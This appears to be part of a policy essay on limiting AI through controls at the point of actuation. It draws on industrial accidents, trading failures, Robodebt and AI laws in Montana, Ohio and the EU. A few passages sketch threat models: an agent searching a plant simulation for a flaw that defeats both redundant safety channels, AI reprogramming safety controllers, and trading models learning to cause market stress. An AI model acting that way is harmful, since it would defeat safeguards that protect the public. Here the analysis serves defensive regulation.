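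A perfect safety system would hold whatever the controller did. Real ones can fail, so an inspector also has to ask how often the controller will trigger them, which depends on the algorithm and on what its owner has told it to maximise. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of an AI that doesn't operate any equipment but analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and finds work that the operator could skip. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips after it, and the reactor's protection system faces more demands than its designers intended.

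The calculation also assumes that failures are random, which is false if a controller searches for them. Suppose both channels run the same program, and one combination of readings and commands in a million makes it miss a dangerous pressure. A plant that meets ten unusual combinations a year would hit the flaw about once in 100,000 years. A capable agent with a simulation of the plant might try a million combinations in an afternoon. If it finds the flaw, both channels fail together, so the second adds no protection. Protection built differently would still work. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for backups that use different algorithms or sensors, because learned components often share design faults. A spring-loaded relief valve differs even more, since it has no program to exploit.

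The three nuclear regulators state that no method exists for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail, so engineers cannot include that probability when they calculate the whole system's risk of failure.

### Therac-25, MCAS and Triton

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked a dangerous beam. The manufacturer left out many of these in the new model and relied on software instead, according to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation of the accidents. As a result, the program that issued the commands also did most of the checking.

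In one of the accidents in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not register the correction. The machine fired the beam at X-ray strength, roughly a hundred times the strength needed for electron treatment, without the metal parts that normally weaken it. The screen showed "Malfunction 54". The operator, who was used to harmless error messages, pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again.

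The older Therac-20 had the same software flaw as the Therac-25, so the two machines offer something close to a controlled comparison. When students at the University of Chicago triggered the flaw on a Therac-20, the machine blew a fuse. The interlocks had masked the error for years, which may be why the manufacturer trusted the software enough to remove them from the Therac-25.

Boeing loosened the limits on MCAS, a program on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees per activation, and it needed a second signal, an unusually high g-force, before it acted. When Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, it removed the g-force requirement at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate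 again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, any number of times.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, the flight-control software that moved the plane's tail to push the nose down. The crew countered it more than twenty times before they lost control. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March after similar false readings, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Under the software's original limit, a single activation caused by the same bad sensor would have moved the tail 0.6 degrees. At the later setting, two uncorrected activations would have moved it 5 degrees. The case strongly supports the proposal's emphasis on authority, because much of the danger came from a higher limit on each activation and the lack of a cap on repeated ones, rather than from sophisticated software.

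The case also shows how a regulator can lose track of how much authority software has. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in fragments, through unconnected groups. Boeing's safety analysis also relied on the pilots as a safeguard and assumed they would respond within seconds. The US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". The version of MCAS that the FAA approved after the crashes compares two sensors, acts once per event and never moves the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

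Like the F-16's ground-avoidance system, MCAS moved an aircraft's control surfaces without a command from the pilot. A safety system that can operate machinery, as well as block commands, is itself a controller and needs its own limits.

In 2017 attackers used malware now known as Triton to target the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware reached the controllers, which twice shut the plant down automatically, and nobody was hurt. In 2022 the US Justice Department made public its charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute, and alleged that the malware was meant to let the plant run dangerously while appearing normal. The shutdowns were fortunate, and partly a result of design, because engineers build such controllers to stop the process when they detect an internal fault.

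The formula λT/2 doesn't account for an intruder who reprograms the safety controller and can then make the probability of failure on demand as high as they like. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required plants to assess the security of their safety systems, so the weakness was more in what plants did than in what the rules required. After the cyberattacks of summer 2026, plant owners can't assume that only people will try to reprogram these controllers. Software with an engineer's password could do it, just as it could reprogram the chlorine pump's PLC.

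### What officials advise for plants and reactors

The December 2025 guidance led by CISA and ASD's ACSC recommends keeping AI outside the plant's control network where possible. The plant would send out the data an AI system needs, preferably through a one-way link, instead of giving the system a standing connection into the network. Where AI does influence control directly, the agencies warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they want set thresholds for falling back to conventional equipment. They also warn that suppliers now build AI into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work, so a plant can end up with a model influencing its controls without having decided to use one. The guidance is voluntary, so any duty to follow it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a statute on critical infrastructure.

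Nuclear regulators have gone further in grading AI by how much it does on its own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 uses a scale from level 0, which means no AI, to level 4. At level 1, AI assists with work that can't affect the plant's safety. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person decides whether to carry them out. At level 3, it acts while a person supervises. At level 4, it runs systems that affect safety, with no human supervision.

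Adelard uses a similar scale of information, advice, limited control and full autonomy, but separates the top two levels mainly by how much authority the system has, while the NRC separates them by how much people supervise. In Adelard's scale, a system with limited control might operate one actuator, or change a setting up to a fixed maximum, while a fully autonomous one plans sequences of actions across several connected systems. Adelard's distinction is more useful for regulation at actuation points, because an inspector can read a maximum off the equipment but can't easily tell how closely a supervisor is paying attention.

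At the level of limited control, Adelard accepts the central argument for gates, that the operator can tolerate the AI's mistakes if conventional hardware caps the AI's output and every output under the cap is safe. Adelard adds that the same would be true of a random number generator, so British operators, who must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, would still have to show that using AI is better than the alternatives.

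"Every output" is a hard condition to meet when a system has several outputs. Adelard requires all combinations of settings within the permitted ranges to be safe, and a system that controls ten settings with ten positions each has ten billion combinations. Even with only two valves, an inlet may be safe fully open and an outlet safe fully closed, but the tank overflows if both happen at once. A separate gate on each valve would allow this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard-analysis method built around such cases, in which every component behaves as intended and the system as a whole still becomes dangerous. A gate on the tank's level would prevent the overflow, so regulators have to identify the dangerous state as well as the controls that lead to it.

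Even then, some errors stay hidden. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates an AI system that significantly affects safety functions as a medium risk if ordinary monitors can detect its failures, and a high risk if they can't, for instance because its outputs are plausible but wrong. These ratings apply the testability condition. The *Route Map* also warns that a system that only advises can be a high risk if it could mislead operators about a critical decision.

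The regulators' joint paper takes a similar position on gates as a whole. If conventional systems limit an AI's inputs and outputs, people may be able to trust the surrounding design instead of the AI. But in some applications, the consequences of failure may be so serious that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all. Nuclear regulators therefore don't leave the choice of controller entirely to the operator, even when a gate is in place.

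The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that the framework was generally sufficient for AI, with some points to clarify. According to NEI Magazine, one of these is that the radiation safety guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks, which leaves the position of an AI adviser unclear. There is less practical experience to draw on. A seven-month British trial, whose results ONR (2026) published in May, concentrated on computer vision and data classification, which are far removed from controlling a reactor.

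Adelard advises regulators to develop their methods on systems up to limited control before taking on fully autonomous ones. When an AI system plans long sequences of actions, nobody can list all the sequences in advance or work out which are safe. A monitor can then react only after the plant has entered a dangerous state, whereas the gate on the car acts while there is still room to stop. Until engineers can better check the AI itself, Adelard expects full autonomy to be limited to uses where safety isn't at stake or where something outside the AI confines it, such as an enclosed space around a robot.

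## Limits in institutions: trading controls and automated government debts

Financial regulators have tried limiting what trading software can do, inspecting the software itself, and combining the two. This makes it possible to compare rules at the actuation point with rules on the algorithm, and investigators have described the failures in unusual detail. Share trades are also among the easier institutional actions to control, because an order is a short message with a price and a quantity, and a computer can check both against a limit before the exchange accepts it.

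### What a broker must check

Only registered brokers can join a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. By 2010 some brokers were letting hedge funds and other customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code. Some ran no checks on those orders, a practice known as "naked access". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, calculated that a faulty algorithm with such access could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes, assuming 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20.

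The SEC ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which it adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to shares, options, bonds and other securities, whether the broker is trading for a customer or for itself. Orders that people type and orders from programs can both contain mistakes, so the rule covers both, and the SEC did not need to define an algorithm.

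The first draft of the rule would have left some orders unchecked. Some private trading venues, which match buyers and sellers much as exchanges do, accept orders directly from subscribers who aren't brokers, so those orders would not have passed through a broker's controls. The final version required the broker that runs such a venue to check its subscribers' orders. The rule achieved complete mediation across a market, which was possible because the law already limited who could connect to an exchange.

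Before sending an order, the broker's software has to confirm that the sender has permission to use the system, that the customer may trade that security and that trading in it hasn't been halted. It then checks the order against a credit limit for the customer, or a capital limit if the broker is trading for itself. The calculation must include unfilled orders, since a fast program can place far more orders than its owner can pay for before the first trades are reported. A broker that allows a customer $1 million across five exchanges can set a limit of $200,000 at each, but can't then raise the limit at one exchange because the customer hasn't used the limit at another.

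The software must also look for mistakes, such as repeated orders or prices far from the market. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on value would let the mistake through. A comparison with the current share price would catch it.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can buy the software from an outside supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the customer, and the customer can't adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that customers would otherwise be policing themselves. A broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker and knows the final client better, but the first broker stays responsible for them. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance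 from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that still fall short because they let an exchange or trading venue set their financial limits without involving them.

The rule doesn't require brokers to detect market manipulation before a trade. Their surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but can look for fraud afterwards. Someone who buys shares just before the close to push up the day's final price may send orders that look like anyone else's, because the offence lies in the purpose and pattern of the orders. The SEC therefore required pre-trade checks only for problems a computer can recognise in time, and left the rest to investigators.

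### Knight Capital, 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had been subject to the rule for a year when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in this program, called Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested Power Peg after the move.

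In July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had formerly switched on Power Peg. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started without its counter and kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that Knight had already filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

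Knight's gates checked orders before they reached the program that split them, and the 212 orders were fine at that point. The error arose afterwards, and Knight had no adequate check between the program and the market. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the program with those that had entered it. The lesson for mediation is that a gate has to come after the last software that can change the command.

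The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At a steady rate, they would have passed the limit within the first second, since $6.65 billion over 45 minutes is about $2.5 million a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits and raised no alarms. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg there too.

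Knight was legally required to keep a gate but didn't have one, even though its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The SEC had estimated that about 1,375 brokers would together spend some 114 million dollars to build or upgrade their systems, which is a quarter of what Knight lost in one morning. Knight also paid a 12 million dollar penalty, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, but the loss hurt the firm far more.

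The case also suggests that regulators who control access to a market need to pay attention to the software that uses it. The SEC faulted Knight for leaving dead code on live servers and for not having a second technician check the installation, and Knight had to hire a consultant to review how it developed its programs. The SEC decided that careless software development could breach a rule about market access, though it didn't approve or ban any algorithm.

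### Citigroup's 444 billion dollar basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell a basket of European shares worth 58 million dollars, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units, creating a basket worth 444 billion dollars. Citigroup's controls blocked 255 billion of it and passed the other 189 billion to a selling algorithm, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The algorithm was designed to sell in portions over the rest of the day, and had sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

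The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of large British financial firms, puts the amount that reached the algorithm slightly higher, at 196 billion dollars, and explains how it got there. The basket contained 349 stocks, and Citigroup had a hard limit of 2 billion dollars on each. The average order was for about 1.3 billion, so most passed. Under that limit alone, the basket could have reached 698 billion dollars without a refusal. A cap on the whole basket would have stopped the order at once. Citigroup's New York desk had used one for about nine years, but the London desk had none that a trader couldn't override.

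The London desk's software normally warned the trader when a basket exceeded 100 million dollars, but that morning it lacked the market data to calculate the total. It displayed a message about the problem near the bottom of a list of 711 alerts. The trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling, and could dismiss the overridable ones without reading them. Missing data had also made the figure the trader relied on to check the order useless. The program substituted −1 for the index price, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed minus 58 million, which looked like the intended amount. A control that checks commands against a limit should block any command it lacks the data to check.

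Other limits inside the selling algorithm worked better. They suspended 242 orders worth 163 billion dollars, for instance when a share's price had moved 15 per cent. The algorithm's slow pace also gave the trader time to find the mistake. The trader found it before Citigroup's monitoring staff did. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The two regulators together fined the firm about 61.6 million pounds.

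Knight's software malfunctioned after a correct instruction, while Citigroup's largely followed the trader's instruction. An inspector could correctly have certified Citigroup's selling algorithm as sound, and the firm would still have sold the shares. A limit on total value would have worked in both cases if the software had enforced it automatically at the last step.

### The dispute over source code

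The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Its *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, proposed limits on orders and new duties for firms that trade automatically. These firms would have had to keep a repository of all the code they used in live trading and every change to it. CFTC and Justice Department staff could have inspected the repository without a subpoena, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *CFTC Proposes Regulation AT for Automated Trading* (2016).

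Trading firms regard their code as their main trade secret, and they objected strongly. According to the legal news service JD Supra, a revised proposal in 2016 required a vote of the commissioners before staff could obtain the code by subpoena or by a procedure called a special call. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo still dissented, writing in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) that the "now notorious" repository undid any public good the rule might achieve.

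The commissioners voted 3–2 in June 2020 to abandon the proposal. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected letting the agency obtain source code without a subpoena, requiring more trading firms to register, and setting a detailed list of required controls. Chairman Heath Tarbert criticised the assumption that automated trading is inherently riskier than other electronic trading, and said the list would have fixed the required controls as they stood in 2015. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the demand for code "likely unconstitutional". Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, cited Knight and the "flash crash" of May 2010 as reasons to keep working on automated trading.

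A code repository might have helped investigators reconstruct Knight's failure, since its history would have shown that someone moved the counter in 2005. Reading the code would have been less likely to prevent the failure, because the new code worked and the danger came from one server that didn't have it. The source code of a trading system built on a neural network would reveal even less, because most of the system's behaviour depends on numbers set in training.

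The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), put the main duty on the exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading, apply its own pre-trade checks to every electronic order, and promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC. As with the Market Access Rule, the requirements are the same whether a person or a program sent the order. Exchanges can choose any reasonable controls. Common ones include price limits, caps on the number of messages and "kill switches" that cut off a trader.

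A control at the exchange covers every order in that market, but the exchange can't see a trader's orders elsewhere. A broker can add up a customer's orders across several exchanges, but not those the customer sends through another broker. Neither exchange controls nor broker controls can fully replace the other, which is an argument for having both.

Consumer and public-interest groups told the CFTC that exchanges may put profits ahead of strict controls because their incentives differ from the public's, and that the principles were too vague to enforce. The CFTC replied that it would examine the exchanges and had penalised breaches of similar principles before. It also said exchanges were already dealing with "most, if not all" of the risks, which led Behnam to ask whether the rule was more than a formality. He cited a surge in Eurodollar futures in 2019, when the volume of data reportedly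 rose tenfold. The exchange responded by raising penalties and cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam approved, but thought a rule requiring message limits in advance could have prevented the episode.

### Europe regulates both

The European Union regulates both the gateway and the algorithm. Its technical standard for trading firms, usually called RTS 6 and in force since January 2018, requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before first using it and before any substantial change. The firm must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, including when markets are under stress. It must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with limits such as caps on the number of securities it trades and the size of its orders. The firm must also review its systems every year.

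RTS 6 also requires firms to block orders with excessive prices, values or volumes, and to limit how often an algorithm can repeat a strategy before a person re-enables it. Firms need a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, and their monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Firms do the testing themselves, so regulators don't have to read or approve every program, although they can ask for details.

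Britain kept similar duties after leaving the EU, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had breached those on both order limits and testing. The firm had tested its systems one at a time but had never followed a trade through all of them, a test that could have exposed the gaps in its controls. The finding suggests that testing is most useful when it covers the controls that block orders as well as the algorithm. A firm could send a fake 444 billion dollar basket through a copy of its systems to see where it stopped.

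### Regulators begin to discuss agents

Financial regulators have started to apply these ideas to AI agents. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents could act without human approval or exceed what their users had authorised, and that their many steps could be hard to trace. It suggested that firms restrict what agents can do, record their actions and decide where a person has to step in. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that also cover agents, but extend to how firms select, test and monitor the AI itself. These guidelines would apply whether a bank uses an agent to pay its bills or to trade.

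In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and act in ways that make it more likely. Firms that rely on similar models might also buy and sell at the same moment. Order limits can't solve either problem. If 50 firms each have a limit of 20 million dollars, together they can sell a billion dollars of shares at once without any firm exceeding its limit. An exchange can limit the damage by halting trading across the whole market when prices fall too far, but a halt can't identify a model that traded to cause the fall.

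### Robodebt

Market gates depend on harm that shows up in a price or a quantity. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when it doesn't. The scheme was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only an annual figure. If someone didn't supply payslips, the system divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

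In a simplified example, a student earns 2,000 Australian dollars in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then has no work and claims a benefit of 550 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above 100. The student earns nothing while claiming, so the full 550 is correct. But averaging the annual income of 26,000 gives 1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by 450. Over the 13 fortnights of benefits, the system calculates an overpayment of 5,850 dollars, although nothing was overpaid. Averaging relies on steady wages, so it fails for casual workers, who are more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

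The scheme used simple division and did not need AI. The calculation was dangerous because the government could turn the result into a debt, pass it to collectors and seize tax refunds. Officials had used the tax data before, but they had usually investigated a case and sought evidence from employers first. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected around 751 million of it.

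The average claim was about 4,070 dollars, an unremarkable sum for a benefit debt, so a cap of 10,000 dollars on each debt would not have stopped the typical one. A cap on the number of debts would have been more effective. If the department could have raised only 20,000 debts a year, it would have taken more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people, and the courts would have had time to intervene. But that cap would also have held back valid debts, because it would have limited how many were raised without checking which were lawful.

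To decide whether a debt is lawful, someone has to know what the person earned in each fortnight, what the statute counts as income and what evidence it requires. A program can check part of this. It could refuse to raise a debt unless the file contained a payslip or bank record for every fortnight in the claim, which would have stopped debts based on averaging alone. It could not verify that the records were genuine or that an official had applied the law to them correctly. The designers would also have had to accept that the law required fortnightly evidence. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the scheme went ahead.

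Someone other than the department that ran the scheme would have had to be responsible for such a check. A broker has a reason to enforce a customer's trading limits because it may have to cover the losses if it lets the customer exceed them. The Australian government, by contrast, had counted on savings from Robodebt, and the people who received false debts had no say over the controls. In 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging in individual cases, but the department neither appealed nor changed the system. It kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared one such debt, Deanna Amato's, invalid. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

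### Where institutional gates work

Gates work best on institutional levers when the size or number of commands is a good guide to the harm they can do. This is true of trades, payments, refunds and orders for goods, especially if one organisation controls access and would lose money by letting a bad command through. Even in these cases, a cap only limits the losses from fraud.

A legislature can't rely on the same kind of limit for decisions about people's rights, such as debts, benefit cuts and visa refusals, because a wrongful refusal can look identical to a proper one in every field that a computer checks. It has to rely mainly on rules about how officials reach the decision, including what evidence and methods they use. When the decision is automated, these are partly rules about the algorithm.

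Gates can still make such decisions slower and easier to correct. They could require an agency to obtain specified evidence, stay under a weekly limit on decisions until an outside body has audited a sample, and give people time to object before it acts. The agency would not collect a debt until it had dealt with any objection. If it planned to cut someone's benefits, it would have to keep paying them in the meantime, because paying the money later wouldn't help someone who needed it for that month's rent.

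## How laws decide whether software is in control

Most laws about AI apply only when software makes the decision or controls the machine, so legislators and judges have to work out when it does. A thermostat is in control and a pocket calculator is not, but much AI falls somewhere in between because a model recommends something and a person agrees to it. Legislators and judges don't have to decide this for a cap on payments, or a delay before a debt takes effect, because these work the same way whether a person or a program made the decision.

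Suppose a water plant uses a language model as an adviser. The model reads the sensors and recommends raising the chlorine dose from 2.4 to 3.6 milligrams per litre, with a two-sentence explanation. The recommendation is wrong because a sensor is dirty, but 3.6 is within the range of 0.5 to 4 that the pump's controller accepts. The operator is eleven hours into her shift and has approved the last 300 recommendations. She clicks "approve" after three seconds, and ordinary software sends the new dose to the pump. She formally controls the pump because she could have refused, but for weeks it has delivered whatever dose the model recommended.

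### Montana: a policy, some time after deployment

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is the closest US law to the proposal to leave algorithms alone and regulate what they operate. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, making Montana the first state with such a law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Under the act, government restrictions on the use of computing resources that infringe people's rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. US lawyers call this standard strict scrutiny, and it is very hard for governments to meet. The act also imposes a duty on deployers who let AI control critical infrastructure.

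The duty is to develop a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as NIST's. It applies when a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part". State law lists 22 kinds of facility, including water systems.

The deployer has to develop this policy "after deploying the system". The act doesn't require the deployer to show the policy to anyone or to follow it, and it sets no deadline, so a plant could connect its model to the pumps in January and start writing the policy in June. MultiState recounts that a stricter original version of the bill would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed this requirement. An inspector can test an off switch by using it, whereas a plant with a good policy may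 still have no way to return the pumps to human control.

It is also unclear which systems the duty covers. An AI system is "critical" if its deployer uses it to make a "consequential decision", or if it is "a substantial factor" in making one. The "substantial factor" wording deals sensibly with the tired operator, because a recommendation she has followed 300 times in a row is surely a substantial factor in the dose. But the act doesn't define "consequential decision". Choosing a chlorine dose is obviously one in ordinary English, but it wouldn't count if a Montana court borrowed the meaning from Colorado's 2024 AI law, which used the term for decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing.

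Even then, the plant would probably be exempt from the duty. The act excludes technology that communicates in natural language to give users information, make recommendations or answer questions, so long as an acceptable-use policy prohibits the generation of unlawful content. The plant's adviser fits this description, and most suppliers of language models have such a policy. A wrong chlorine dose isn't unlawful content. If an older neural network with no chat window recommended the same dose of 3.6, the exclusion would not apply, although the pump and the danger would be the same. The click may well be what exempts the plant, since a court might decide that a language model that sent its dose straight to the pump was no longer just informing a user.

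The act's protection of computing creates a different problem for regulation at actuation points. It defines computational resources to include hardware, software, algorithms, sensors and anything else that facilitates the "control" of data, so it protects the PLC that runs the chlorine pump as much as the model. A state agency that wanted to require a dose limit in every PLC might therefore have to satisfy strict scrutiny. It would probably succeed, since preventing mass poisoning is a compelling interest and a dose limit is a narrow measure, but the agency would carry the burden of proof. The act's examples of compelling interests include making infrastructure operators develop a risk management policy, but don't mention limits on the machinery. The Montana Code Annotated places that duty, in *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), under a chapter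 on state agency actions that affect private property.

Local officials already have trouble telling what the act permits. When a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Broadview, residents crowded into county meetings, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require a two-thirds vote for such projects. The act lists nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, so the county has some power over them. But Mark Morse, the chair of the county commission, told Vanderby, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (*How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation*, 2026).

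Other states have mostly moved more slowly than Montana or kept less of its law. The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state legislators from the conservative group ALEC, copies Montana's right to compute but leaves out the duty on infrastructure. New Hampshire's House voted on a right-to-compute bill in March 2026 and its Senate in May, but the bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026). Democrats have since gained a majority in the state's House and are preparing a series of bills on particular uses of AI, Matherly reported in December in *New Hampshire legislators seek to regulate AI one issue at a time* (2026).

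An Ohio House committee approved the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* with a better version of the duty. The policy would be due before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. The bill has no exclusion for natural language and doesn't use the term "consequential decision". It exempts a system that is "capable of completing only" procedural or preparatory tasks, or of carrying out only what a person has already decided. A model that can only write on the operator's screen would probably be exempt, but one that has the pump's password would not be, even if its owner had told it to wait for approval every time. This distinction is more useful to an inspector, who can check what software can do by examining its permissions.

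Both states also require or suggest consulting "ISO/IEC 4200". The international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, so Ohio's drafters seem to have copied Montana's mistake.

### The AI Act: what the supplier had in mind

The definition of an AI system in the European Union's 2024 AI Act easily covers the plant's adviser. To qualify, software must work out from its inputs what to produce, and the result must be able to affect the physical or digital world. A recommendation counts as such a result, whether or not anyone approves it.

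The act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, so meeting the definition is not enough to trigger them. High-risk systems are either AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices, or AI for uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing from the law firm McCann FitzGerald (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines also require the operator to be a "critical entity" that the authorities have designated under a separate directive. The same adviser in a small town's undesignated water plant would therefore not be high-risk under the infrastructure heading.

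*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) rewrote the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. Software that serves only efficiency, convenience or automation, with no bearing on safety, doesn't qualify, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety always does.

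If the supplier sells the adviser as a way to save chlorine, the adviser's purpose is efficiency. It could still qualify because its failure can cause harm, since too much chlorine can make people ill and too little lets bacteria survive. The supplier would reply that a bad recommendation endangers nobody until the operator approves it. The regulation has no rule for failures that cause harm only after a person acts on them.

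The European Commission has tried to help with examples in draft guidelines, which came out in May 2026, before the new definition, and which courts would not have to follow. The Commission's web page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, classifies software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not software that analyses traffic without triggering any changes. This is close to a test of actuation. A tool that warns a grid's control room of coming outages is also not high-risk, because it doesn't act by itself and a false warning creates no outage. That example doesn't address the opposite mistake, in which the tool misses a real outage and an operator who has come to depend on it does nothing.

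Other examples don't fit this pattern. A real-time translation tool is high-risk if transport staff need it to talk to drivers, even though it doesn't operate anything. The Commission also classifies two almost identical tools for electricity grids differently. Software that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. The chlorine adviser could fall into either category, because it supports a decision about a critical function and a human operator is supposed to check its advice.

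A product's intended purpose depends on how its supplier describes it. To stop suppliers from exploiting this, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's purpose if the supplier presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. In Montana, by contrast, an acceptable-use policy is one of the factors that exempt a chatbot from the law. In the EU, if the supplier clearly excluded water treatment but the plant used the model for it anyway, in a way that made it high-risk, the plant could take on the legal duties of a provider.

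A system on the Annex III list can still escape under Article 6(3) of the act, provided it doesn't profile people. There are four exemptions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's judgement.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

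Montana's act has nearly the same four exemptions. None of them fits the chlorine adviser well. The second covers software that refines work a person has already done, but the operator sees the problem only after the model has solved it. A program that collected the overnight readings into a table would be doing preparatory work, whereas the adviser proposes the dose itself. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemptions to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than a minor supporting task.

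The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft guidelines as saying that a supplier can't avoid high-risk status under the AI Act merely by adding human oversight, because oversight doesn't change what the system is for. On this reading, oversight can only help to show that one of the exemptions applies. Once a system is high-risk, the Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it properly, and to make them aware of automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a machine suggests.

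These duties do not apply yet. The July regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a system's type and model, so a supplier that sold one copy of an advisory system in November 2027 could still sell identical copies in 2030. However, suppliers revise language models so often that few will stay identical for that long. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This deadline matters for water because towns own many of the plants.

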